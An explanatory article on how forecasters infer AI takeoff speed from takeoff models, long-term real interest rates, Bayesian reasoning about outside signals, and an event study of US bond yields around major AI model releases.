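# How forecasters infer AI takeoff speed from market prices, corporate behaviour and insider signals

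## What takeoff speed means and what an outside signal can show

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from useful but limited tools to systems that can do nearly all of the thinking work that people do, and possibly much more. Takeoff speed is measured by how long AI takes to pass from a stated lower level of capability or impact to a stated higher one. Forecasters' estimates range from months to decades. A shorter takeoff would give governments, companies and the public less time to see what was happening and respond.

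The most direct evidence about takeoff speed is inside a handful of AI laboratories, where staff can see how much of the research their own AI systems now do. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the acceleration of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They expect outsiders who infer it from indirect signals to do far worse than laboratories that monitor it themselves. Most people have only indirect signals: long-term interest rates, share prices, spending on data centres, prediction markets (where contracts pay out if a stated event happens), the products that laboratories sell, and what laboratory employees do with their shares and careers.

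### Where the clock starts and stops

There is no standard pair of milestones for measuring takeoff speed. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, and called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic output instead, and called a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be extremely fast by any historical standard, so a takeoff that one person calls slow can be faster than one that another person calls moderate.

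In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson defined takeoff speed as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He set the starting point below human level because he thought the larger disagreement was about the stretch from limited but hugely valuable AI to human-level AI. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work so that AI could do the task, and could finish rearranging it within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the work. The definition therefore measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone is using it.

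He admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. One success, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He estimates that at 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion if organisations used it wherever it was profitable.

Davidson calculates the length of takeoff from how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train the 100% system than the 20% one, and how fast effective compute grows. His best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four factors of ten, though he finds anything from one to eight factors of ten plausible. In a simple version of the calculation, where AI does none of the research, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half a factor of ten a year, so takeoff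 lasts eight years (4 divided by 0.5). A fuller model, in which partly automated research speeds up further research, lowers his best guess to about five years. When he runs that model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, the median is about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, measures takeoff from a different milestone, the superhuman coder, to superintelligence. A company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Superintelligence is AI that is twice as far above the best human professional, at every cognitive task, as the best professional is above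 the median one.

Two further milestones lie in between, a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long human researchers would need by themselves, then estimated how much AI help would shorten it. For example, they allow 19 years of unaided human work to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. But they expect AI to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 25 at the start of that step and by 250 at the end, and their median dates for the two milestones are only four months apart. Assuming a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, about a year later, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They hold training compute fixed, so they are forecasting a software-only takeoff, in which AI doing AI research drives rapid improvement without matching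 growth in hardware. In a later disclaimer, they said the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

Davidson's three years and Kokotajlo and Lifland's one year measure different intervals. Davidson's ends at AI that equals human professionals, and he treats the further step to superintelligence separately (his best guess is under a year). The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since changed its starting milestone to an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

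As of late 2026, forecasters still disagree widely about takeoff speed. In the podcast interview *AXRP: Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with a roughly one in five chance that it takes more than ten. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. More sceptically, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that any fast takeoff that depends on discoveries about the physical world must wait for experiments that intelligence alone cannot speed up.

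### Dates and speeds

A timeline forecasts the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, but it does not show how fast takeoff will be. Suppose AI reaches Davidson's 100% point in January 2036. If it reached the 20% point, where it could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, in January 2028, takeoff would last eight years. If it reached the 20% point only in April 2035, takeoff would last nine months. A forecast of January 2036 would be exactly right in both cases.

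The two histories also look very different along the way. By 2032, the slow one has had four years of AI that could add trillions of dollars to output, while the economy in the fast one may still look ordinary. Someone who found little trace of AI in the 2032 economy would have some reason to doubt the slow history and hardly any to doubt the fast one. People who cite a quiet economy as evidence against fast takeoff often miss this. A quiet economy can be evidence that no takeoff is coming soon, but if one is coming by 2036, it suggests a fast one.

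Forecasters also treat timelines and takeoff separately. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, presents the results of its research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) as predictions about timelines. It leaves takeoff, the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, to other models. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This changed his timeline but did not by itself imply a faster takeoff.

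Subtracting one published median date from another doesn't give a forecaster's median takeoff time. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for the automated coder and for AI better than top human experts were about three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was around 1.25 years, so subtracting the dates would more than double his estimate. The time until the automated coder and the time from then until AI better than top human experts both have a long tail of slow outcomes, which makes the median of the total longer than the sum of the two medians.

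Arrival dates and takeoff speeds may still be correlated to some extent. In Davidson's framework, AI that is easier to develop arrives earlier and takes off faster. His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a probability of about 25% for a takeoff of under a year, rising to about 40% if human-level AI needs 100,000 times less training compute than his median assumption. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a similar correlation. Kokotajlo, who helped to build that model, was not sure the correlation was right, because if AI arrives late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast. Since people who model the relationship are unsure of its direction, evidence that AI will arrive early is weak evidence about takeoff speed.

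### Capability and economic impact

Davidson also separates capabilities takeoff, which concerns what AI can do, from impact takeoff, which concerns how quickly its effects grow in some part of the world. He considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, such as the number of years growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%, because it is easy to observe. He decided against it because capabilities might explode while bottlenecks delayed any effect on output.

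Davidson's estimates suggest that AI's impact could lag well behind its capabilities. His post allows about three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them, but about ten years for organisations to go from using it in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%. (The second figure assumes that the AI does what its makers intend.) He expects adoption to be slower because new technologies typically take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organisations that face replacement will try to block AI, and people will be cautious about handing over decisions. But he expects impact to follow capability closely in AI research, where regulation will probably be less restrictive and laboratories have strong reasons to use their own systems.

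A laboratory might even delay selling its best system and use it to build the next one. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI will still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it becomes able to disempower humanity, though he calls that figure especially fragile. Sarma and colleagues describe the same possibility as fast progress inside laboratories with slow diffusion outside them.

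Company revenue and economic growth respond to AI's economic impact. Interest rates and share prices can move earlier, but only to the extent that investors foresee that impact and believe they can profit from it. A takeoff in capability alone could therefore be mostly over before any of these signals moved much.

Forecasts and prices could also disagree without either being wrong about the technology, because they can rest on different assumptions about regulation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say their forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Investors have to price what they expect to happen, including any regulation.

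### The "if it were near" argument

Nearly every argument from outside signals has the same form: if fast takeoff were near, actor X would do Y; X is not doing Y; so fast takeoff is not near. The online essay *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* collects examples: if superintelligence were near, OpenAI would not sell advertisements, Anthropic would not advertise jobs for software developers, and OpenAI's employees would not sell their shares. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* similarly gives as one reason for doubt that stock prices do not reflect an expectation of artificial general intelligence within five years.

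The argument is logically valid. If X would certainly do Y when fast takeoff is near, and X does not do Y, then fast takeoff is not near. But laboratories, investors and employees have many reasons for what they do, so the most anyone can usually claim is that X would be somewhat more likely to do Y if fast takeoff were near. The strength of the evidence is then measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A forecaster updates a belief by writing it as odds and multiplying them by this ratio.

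Here is an illustrative case, with invented numbers. Someone gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that fast takeoff is near, which is odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. They think that laboratories would go on hiring engineers with probability 0.90 if the hypothesis were true and 0.98 if it were false. Then they see the laboratories hiring:

0.43 × (0.90 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.39

Odds of 0.39 correspond to a probability of about 28%, so the observation supports the sceptic's view but lowers the belief by only two percentage points. Hiring would be the strong evidence people often take it to be only if it were very unlikely under fast takeoff. If its probability under fast takeoff were 0.10 instead of 0.90, the same observation would cut the belief from 30% to about 4%. The dispute is therefore about that probability, and the fact that laboratories are hiring does not settle it.

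On the original numbers, a halt in hiring has a probability of 0.10 if the hypothesis is true and 0.02 if it is false, a ratio of five, so seeing one would raise the belief from 30% to about 68%. An expected event changes beliefs little when it happens and a great deal when it doesn't. If hiring lowers the probability of fast takeoff, a halt must raise it, so the two can't both count as evidence against it. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* argues that some critics break this rule by taking new hires as proof that AI does not work and cost cuts as proof that the company is failing.

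### Three questions for any signal

Nobody has measured the numbers needed to calculate a likelihood ratio for these cases, but three questions help to judge whether the ratio is likely to be far from one.

How much a signal can show depends partly on what the actor knows. A bond trader may know no more about unreleased models than any newspaper reader, whereas a laboratory's staff may use them months before the public does. Insiders may well have better information than outsiders about timelines, but not much better information about takeoff speed. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said in an AI Futures Project post that he had private information that pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. In the same post he expected the next year to bring little empirical evidence about takeoff speed, because disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than the value of any measurement.

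A person who expects a fast takeoff may gain nothing by acting on that belief, so their behaviour may not reveal it. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* argues that a laboratory that thought superintelligence probable would still want to build advertising or health features as a hedge. A few hundred engineers cost little compared with training a new model, and their products would pay off if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. People can also act as if they expect a fast takeoff when they do not. Sarma and colleagues point out that a firm may invest heavily in AI infrastructure without having concluded that transformative AI (AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival) is imminent, because falling behind a rival that got there first would be catastrophic.

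An act is evidence about takeoff speed only if it is more likely under one speed than the other. "Fast takeoff is near" is a claim about both date and speed, and a signal can bear on the date alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives 20% to a fast takeoff that starts soon, 20% to a slow one that starts soon, and 60% to no takeoff for decades. They then observe calm in some market, which they think has a probability of 0.5 if takeoff of either sort is coming soon and 0.9 if it is not. Their probabilities for a fast takeoff soon and a slow takeoff soon both drop from 20% to about 14%. They have therefore learned nothing about whether a takeoff that starts soon would be fast, though the first drop could look like evidence about speed if seen alone. To learn about speed, they would need to observe an act that makes sense under one speed but not the other. A laboratory keeping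 its best model off the market to use it for research might be such an act, since giving up sales for one year is far easier to justify than for ten.

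## What long-term interest rates say about expected transformation

Governments borrow some money for 30 years or more by selling bonds. Anyone who buys one of these bonds must judge, at least implicitly, what money will be worth to them decades from now. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, that the bonds' interest rates therefore show how likely investors think transformative AI is.

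Their argument concerns real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. The cleanest measure is the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. (A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it to its end date, and it falls when the bond's price rises.) The argument has four steps:

1. People who expect to be much richer in future, or dead, have less reason to save.
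2. When people want to save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract loans, so real interest rates rise. Long-term real rates would therefore be high if investors expected transformative AI, whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone.
3. Long-term real rates are not high.
4. So either investors do not expect transformative AI within the life of these bonds, or they are wrong and the bonds are mispriced.

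This is another "if it were near" argument, applied to bond investors. Its advantage over arguments from hiring or advertising is that economic theory gives an estimate of how far rates should rise.

### How growth and extinction raise interest rates

Someone who lends a dollar today instead of spending it gets back e^(rT) dollars after T years, where r is the real interest rate, continuously compounded. Whether the loan is worth making depends on how much they will value an extra dollar then compared with today.

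People value a dollar received in T years less than a dollar today for up to three reasons. They may be impatient, which multiplies the future dollar's value by e^(−ρT), where ρ is their rate of time preference. They may not be alive to spend it. If the annual risk of extinction is δ, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). And they may be richer by then, so an extra dollar matters less. Economists usually assume that when consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra dollar is multiplied by e^(−σgT) over T years, where σ measures aversion to uneven consumption. When σ is 1, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar half as much.

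If the interest more than makes up for these losses, people lend more and the rate falls. If it doesn't, they lend less and the rate rises. It settles where the two balance:

e^(rT) × e^(−ρT) × e^(−δT) × e^(−σgT) = 1

which gives

r = ρ + σg + δ

In a version of the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate equals time preference (ρ), plus aversion to uneven consumption (σ) multiplied by growth, plus the annual risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in ρ, and their later paper defines σ as the inverse of the one used here.

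If time preference is 1%, σ is 1 and there is no extinction risk, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI that does what people want, implies a rate of 31%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data they used.

### The historical evidence

The post compares real rates with the growth that followed in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, using data on inflation-linked bonds from 1985 at the earliest. Growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be higher when real rates were higher. A line fitted to the data predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade for the United States, where the ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% for the United Kingdom, where it was −0.2%. That is about one extra percentage point of growth for each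 extra point on the real rate. The post warns against taking this line too seriously, because the ten-year periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together.

Later that year, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) studied a much larger sample in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They used surveys of professional forecasters' expectations for growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries. To estimate each country's real interest rate, they subtracted expected inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year government bonds. For the 62 countries where they had prices for insurance against government default, they also subtracted an allowance for that risk. Real rates were higher where expected growth was higher, and the two tended to rise and fall together from one survey to the next. To test whether growth expectations were causing the changes in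 rates, they also looked at bursts of valuable new patents, which should raise expected growth without affecting rates in other ways. They found that rates rose with these bursts too.

Other economists had found a weak or negative relationship. One reason is that causation can run the other way over a year or two, because the economy slows when a central bank raises interest rates. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds a positive relationship over longer periods, and that the earlier studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both.

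This is reasonable evidence that expected growth raises long-term rates when growth varies by a few percentage points. No country in these data grew at close to 30% a year for a decade, so the claim about transformative AI depends on the theory.

Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to existential risk, so they relied on studies of individuals who learn that they will live longer or die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the first step of the argument, that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. But a person who expects to die early can still leave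 money to their children, which nobody can do if everyone dies, so extinction risk might reduce saving more.

### How high rates should be

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%.

Chow and colleagues estimated what interest rates would be if investors shared the views of AI forecasters, using probabilities based on the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. They assumed a 2% chance of transformative AI arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year until 2036 and 4% a year until 2052. They also assumed that, if it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, the 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there is no chance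 of transformative AI.

They then varied the probabilities:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (the Cotra case) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of under ten years. If their model is right, that is hard to dispute, because nobody could overlook a 6.5-point increase in rates. But without AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, when the actual rate was 1.6%. That 1.2-point error is larger than the predicted effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues reply that the useful result is the difference between the predictions with and without AI, and that a fuller model would lower both. But we can observe only one rate, which reflects many things besides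 investors' beliefs about AI. US 30-year real rates rose by about two percentage points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues themselves attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. Low rates are therefore evidence against a widespread belief that transformative AI is probable and close, but investors could easily believe it has a 10% or 20% chance of arriving within two decades without a detectable effect on rates.

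Forecasters' expectations have since moved much closer to the bottom rows of that table. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

### Why a bond yield says little about speed

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a bond yield responds to the chance and speed of transformation. Time preference is 1%, σ is 1, there is no extinction risk, and the bond pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years.

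If everyone is sure that growth will stay at 2%, the rule gives a yield of 3.00%. The bond's price today is e^(−0.03 × 30), or about $0.407.

Now suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will jump to 10% a year after year 10 and stay there. In that world, people will be so much richer by year 30 that the dollar is worth only e^(−(0.3 + 0.2 + 2.0)), or about $0.082, to them today. (The three terms are 30 years of impatience, ten years of growth at 2% and 20 years of growth at 10%.) The price is the average over the two worlds:

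0.9 × 0.407 + 0.1 × 0.082 ≈ 0.374

This corresponds to a yield of about 3.28%.

If the possible jump were instead to 30% growth a year, the economy would double about every two years and four months after the jump, rather than every seven years as at 10%. A dollar at year 30 would then be worth about $0.0015 today. But the bond's price falls only to about $0.366, and its yield rises to about 3.35%. Tripling the growth rate after the jump therefore adds 0.07 percentage points to the original yield of 3.28%. Doubling the chance of a jump to 10% growth has a larger effect, adding 0.30 points and taking the yield to 3.58%.

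This is because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the world in which nothing unusual happens. Once people in the other world are rich enough to have little use for the dollar, making them even richer hardly changes the price. Averaging the two worlds' growth rates and putting the result into the rule would wrongly give a yield of 4.87% for the 30% case, instead of 3.35%.

A slower takeoff makes even less difference. If growth climbs steadily from 2% in year 10 to 30% in year 20, instead of jumping overnight, yields differ by less than 0.005 percentage points. Chow and colleagues say more generally that their argument holds whether takeoff is slow or fast, as long as people end up much richer before the bond pays out.

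In principle, the yield on a bond that matures soon after takeoff begins could reveal more about takeoff speed. In the same example, a 12-year bond would yield about 3.12% if growth might jump to 10%, and about 3.37% if it might jump to 30%. But a 29% chance of a jump to 10% would also give 3.37%. Forecasters could use yields on bonds of different lengths to separate takeoff's speed from its probability only if investors agreed on when takeoff would start and forecasters knew that date.

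### When money loses its value

Extinction is the limiting case, because a bond is worth buying only if someone will be alive to spend what it pays. Andrews and Farboodi point out that extreme abundance could also make bonds worthless. If AI let everyone have whatever they wanted, an extra dollar would be of no use, so nobody would give up anything today to have one later.

In both cases, the payment might still arrive in full, but today's buyer should value it at zero. If the probability of ending up in one of these worlds by the time a bond pays out is p, the bond's price falls by a fraction p and its yield rises by −ln(1 − p) ÷ T, where T is the number of years until the bond pays out. For a 30-year bond, a 10% probability adds about 0.35 percentage points, raising the yield in the illustrative example from 3.00% to 3.35%. A jump to 30% growth gave the same yield to two decimal places.

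So nobody could tell from a rise in yields whether investors were expecting paradise or extinction. In Chow and colleagues' larger model, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% also makes little difference, increasing the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Andrews and Farboodi describe a way to tell when something other than the risk of extinction or total abundance, either of which would make money worthless, must be affecting prices. For example, two assets that pay out on the same day might cost $0.40 and $0.50 without that risk. A 10% chance that money becomes worthless lowers the prices to $0.36 and $0.45, so the first still costs 80% as much as the second. If that ratio changes, investors must have changed their minds about something else, such as future inflation.

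None of this applies to a catastrophe that people survive. Survivors would be poor, so a safe bond would be worth more to them than in normal times. People who fear such a disaster may save more, which lowers interest rates. The second step of the argument therefore depends on which kind of catastrophe investors fear.

### Objections to the argument

Uncertainty about growth can lower interest rates even without a risk of catastrophe, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. Chow and colleagues show that uncertain growth lowers the interest rate by ½σ²V, where V is the variance of growth. They accept that news which raises expected growth could therefore lower interest rates, but only if it also makes growth much less certain. With σ at 1, cancelling out one extra percentage point of expected growth would take a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.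 When they added a 20% chance that the economy stagnates by 2053 to the Cotra case, the 30-year rate still rose by 2.1 percentage points.

Professional investors disagree about which effect will be larger. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that an AI productivity surge was pushing up estimates of the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, argues that AI could lower real neutral rates in the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth, because people would save as a precaution and want safe assets.

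A more serious difficulty is that the gains from AI may go to people who don't set bond prices. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI can shift wealth towards people who own risky assets. If the people who buy safe bonds don't share in those gains, or their labour loses value, they may expect to be poorer even as the economy booms, and so they save more.

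Chow and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They replied, first, that prices depend mostly on the wealthy, who would want to save less if they expected to become extremely rich, and second, that the economy could not grow by 30% a year without nearly everyone benefiting. The first reply is weak if the wealthy keep most of their money in shares and leave others to set bond prices. The second depends on whether gains spread at all widely, which growth in total output does not guarantee.

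A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had presented a model in which AI affects interest rates in the opposite direction. In the model, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns on that day relative to other households, so households race to accumulate capital beforehand. Because they all do this, they give up consumption without any of them getting ahead.

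Interest rates rise even though the extra saving increases the amount of capital and so lowers what it earns in production. Owning capital also gives a household a claim on future AI labour, and lending money does not, so lenders want compensation for giving up that claim. When AI labour is divided in proportion to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. The result relies on the assumption that bonds don't count towards a household's share, because otherwise lenders wouldn't be giving up a claim.

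Interest rates of 2% or 3% are even stronger evidence that people do not expect transformative AI soon if the 2025 model is right, but hardly evidence at all if the 2026 model is right. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about who owns what and what ownership will buy, and the history of interest rates cannot show which assumptions are correct.

Growth may also not make people feel as rich as the rule assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. A person who expects to afford ten times as much of what they already buy has little reason to save, but one who expects to be able to buy 50 more years of healthy life in 20 years' time has a strong reason. Chow and colleagues cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however much consumption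 grows. In that case, the prospect of beneficial AI would not raise interest rates. The prospect of extinction would still raise them, so low rates could still be evidence that investors do not expect AI to kill everyone soon.

New goods and falling prices also make the real interest rate harder to measure. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) suggests that AI might make tutoring and medical diagnosis far cheaper while other prices hardly change, and that only some people would use the cheaper services. People would then face different rates of inflation, so the same bond would give them different real returns.

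Another common objection is that hardly anyone can borrow more because they expect the world to end. A person who thinks it will probably end in ten years would like to borrow heavily and never repay, but no bank will lend on that basis. Chow and colleagues answer that rates can rise without anyone borrowing more, because people with savings can save less. In the models they review where households can't borrow, the interest rate depends on whoever most wants to save. Limits on borrowing lower the rate, but in the simplest of these models it still responds to growth and extinction risk by exactly as much as it would without them. This seems a good answer, provided that the people with savings are among those who expect the world to end.

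Most investors may never have thought seriously about transformative AI. Prices can only reflect what traders believe, and a small group with unusual beliefs may not have enough money to move the market for US government debt. Chow and colleagues reply that correcting the mistake would be very profitable. They estimate that if long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, someone betting against US government bonds could make part of a $1 trillion gain. They also give examples of investors working out things they had not been told. After the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the shares of lithium producers rose by 461%, although the use of lithium in the bomb was secret.

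The lithium traders could expect to find out fairly soon whether they were right, but someone who bets against 30-year bonds may wait many years and could run out of money first if rates fall. Still, investors do not seem to be ignoring AI altogether, since Andrews and Farboodi find that bond yields fall, rather than rise, around the release of major AI models.

Takeoff speed matters for a bet on rising interest rates because the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. In a slow takeoff, people would see growth accelerate, rates would rise, and anyone who had made the bet would get rich. If AI went from unremarkable to lethal overnight, rates would have no time to adjust and the bet would never pay. Chow and colleagues mention this possibility but think it a weak reason not to bet, because it requires both a very sudden takeoff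 and investors who fail to see it coming. Still, traders who expect a sudden, lethal takeoff have less reason to push rates up than traders who expect a gradual one, so low rates are slightly less surprising before a fast takeoff than before a slow one.

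## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

An event study, which tests whether prices move unusually around a set of dated events, can separate the effect of AI news on interest rates from some other influences. Suppose a bond yields 4.25% three weeks before an event and 4.15% three weeks after it. Slow-changing influences, such as the size of the government's debt or the age of the population, can explain little of the difference. Other news from those six weeks might explain it, but the effects of such news should roughly cancel out over many events, unless the events tend to coincide with one kind of news.

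An event study can detect only changes in investors' expectations. If every investor were already certain that AI would transform the economy, and a new model was exactly as good as they expected, its release would not move yields.

### The releases and the tests

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study US government bond yields before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. The dates run from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. The paper covers yields from 15 trading days (about three weeks) before each release to 15 trading days after it, then repeats the analysis with 30 trading days on each side. Both periods start before the release because some people see models early. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

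More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of these windows overlap. For example, 8 August 2025 was three trading days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and one trading day after OpenAI released GPT-5. Andrews and Farboodi's regression treats the change in yields on such a day as the sum of the typical effect three days after a release and the typical effect one day after. Adding up the typical effects for every day in the window gives the total movement around a release. The regression fully corrects for the overlap only if every release affects yields in the same way, which is unlikely, but Andrews and Farboodi think an imperfect correction is better than none.

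They then use two tests to judge how often chance would produce movements as large as the ones they found. In the permutation test, they replace the real release dates with random dates from the same years 5,000 times, recalculating the result each time. This assumes that the timing of releases within a year is effectively random, which would be wrong if one laboratory's release prompted others to release theirs sooner. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the pattern of release dates and sliding the history of yields backwards and forwards against it by up to 199 trading days. It assumes that daily changes in yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release it includes, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

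### Yields fall around releases

On average, yields fall around the model releases, by more than 0.10 percentage points at some maturities. The falls begin up to three weeks before a release, and yields are still lower six weeks after it. If the releases were good news about AI, Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should have risen.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect and the test's other assumptions held. Anyone who tests many bonds will get some low p-values by luck, so Andrews and Farboodi report p-values corrected for the number of bonds they tested:

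| Test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |

Only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, the usual significance threshold. To allow for having tried two windows, they suggest doubling the smaller p-value in each row, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that yields fall around releases. A p-value of 0.039 does not mean there is a 96% chance that AI news lowers yields. If something else tended to happen at the same time as the releases, the p-value could be low even if AI had no effect.

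The pattern is also odd in two ways. First, in the September 2025 version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell more often around releases than around random dates, but the moves were no larger. They had expected unusually large moves in both directions, as some releases impressed investors and others disappointed them. Second, if investors had noticed that releases lower yields, they should have bought bonds in advance, which would have weakened the effect of later releases. Repeated falls make sense only if AI news kept surprising investors in the same direction for three years, or if the falls have another cause.

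### Sorting the releases by what forecasters learned

Some releases show that AI is advancing faster than people thought, and others are disappointing. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. They track the median forecast of when a single AI system will first pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They label a release "faster" if this forecast moved to an earlier date over the 15 trading days on each side of the release, and "slower" if it moved to a later date. This gives 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones.

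Yields fell mainly around the faster releases. For these releases, the corrected p-values are 0.007 with the shorter window and 0.040 with the longer one in the permutation test, and 0.030 and 0.120 in the time-shift test. For the slower releases, all the corrected p-values are at least 0.7.

This comparison alone does not show that the two groups differ, because similar true effects can be significant in one group and not in the other. A better test is to rank the releases by how far the forecast moved and compare that ranking with the one for yields. With the shorter window, the two rankings match fairly closely. The correlation for ten-year inflation-linked bonds is 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match), and the corrected p-value across all the bonds is 0.003. With the longer window, there is no significant relationship.

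The results for the faster releases also held up reasonably well when Andrews and Farboodi tested other explanations. When they allowed for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, yields still fell. At long maturities, the falls were also unusual compared with movements around central bank meetings, inflation reports and technology conferences. One pair of releases, GPT-4 and Claude 1, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the collapse could have affected yields by itself. MIT's Sloan School of Management explains in a summary of the 2025 version that looking at many releases together reduces the influence of such coincidences. Leaving out any one date makes little difference to the results, and leaving out two or three never reverses their direction, though omitting some combinations makes them statistically insignificant.

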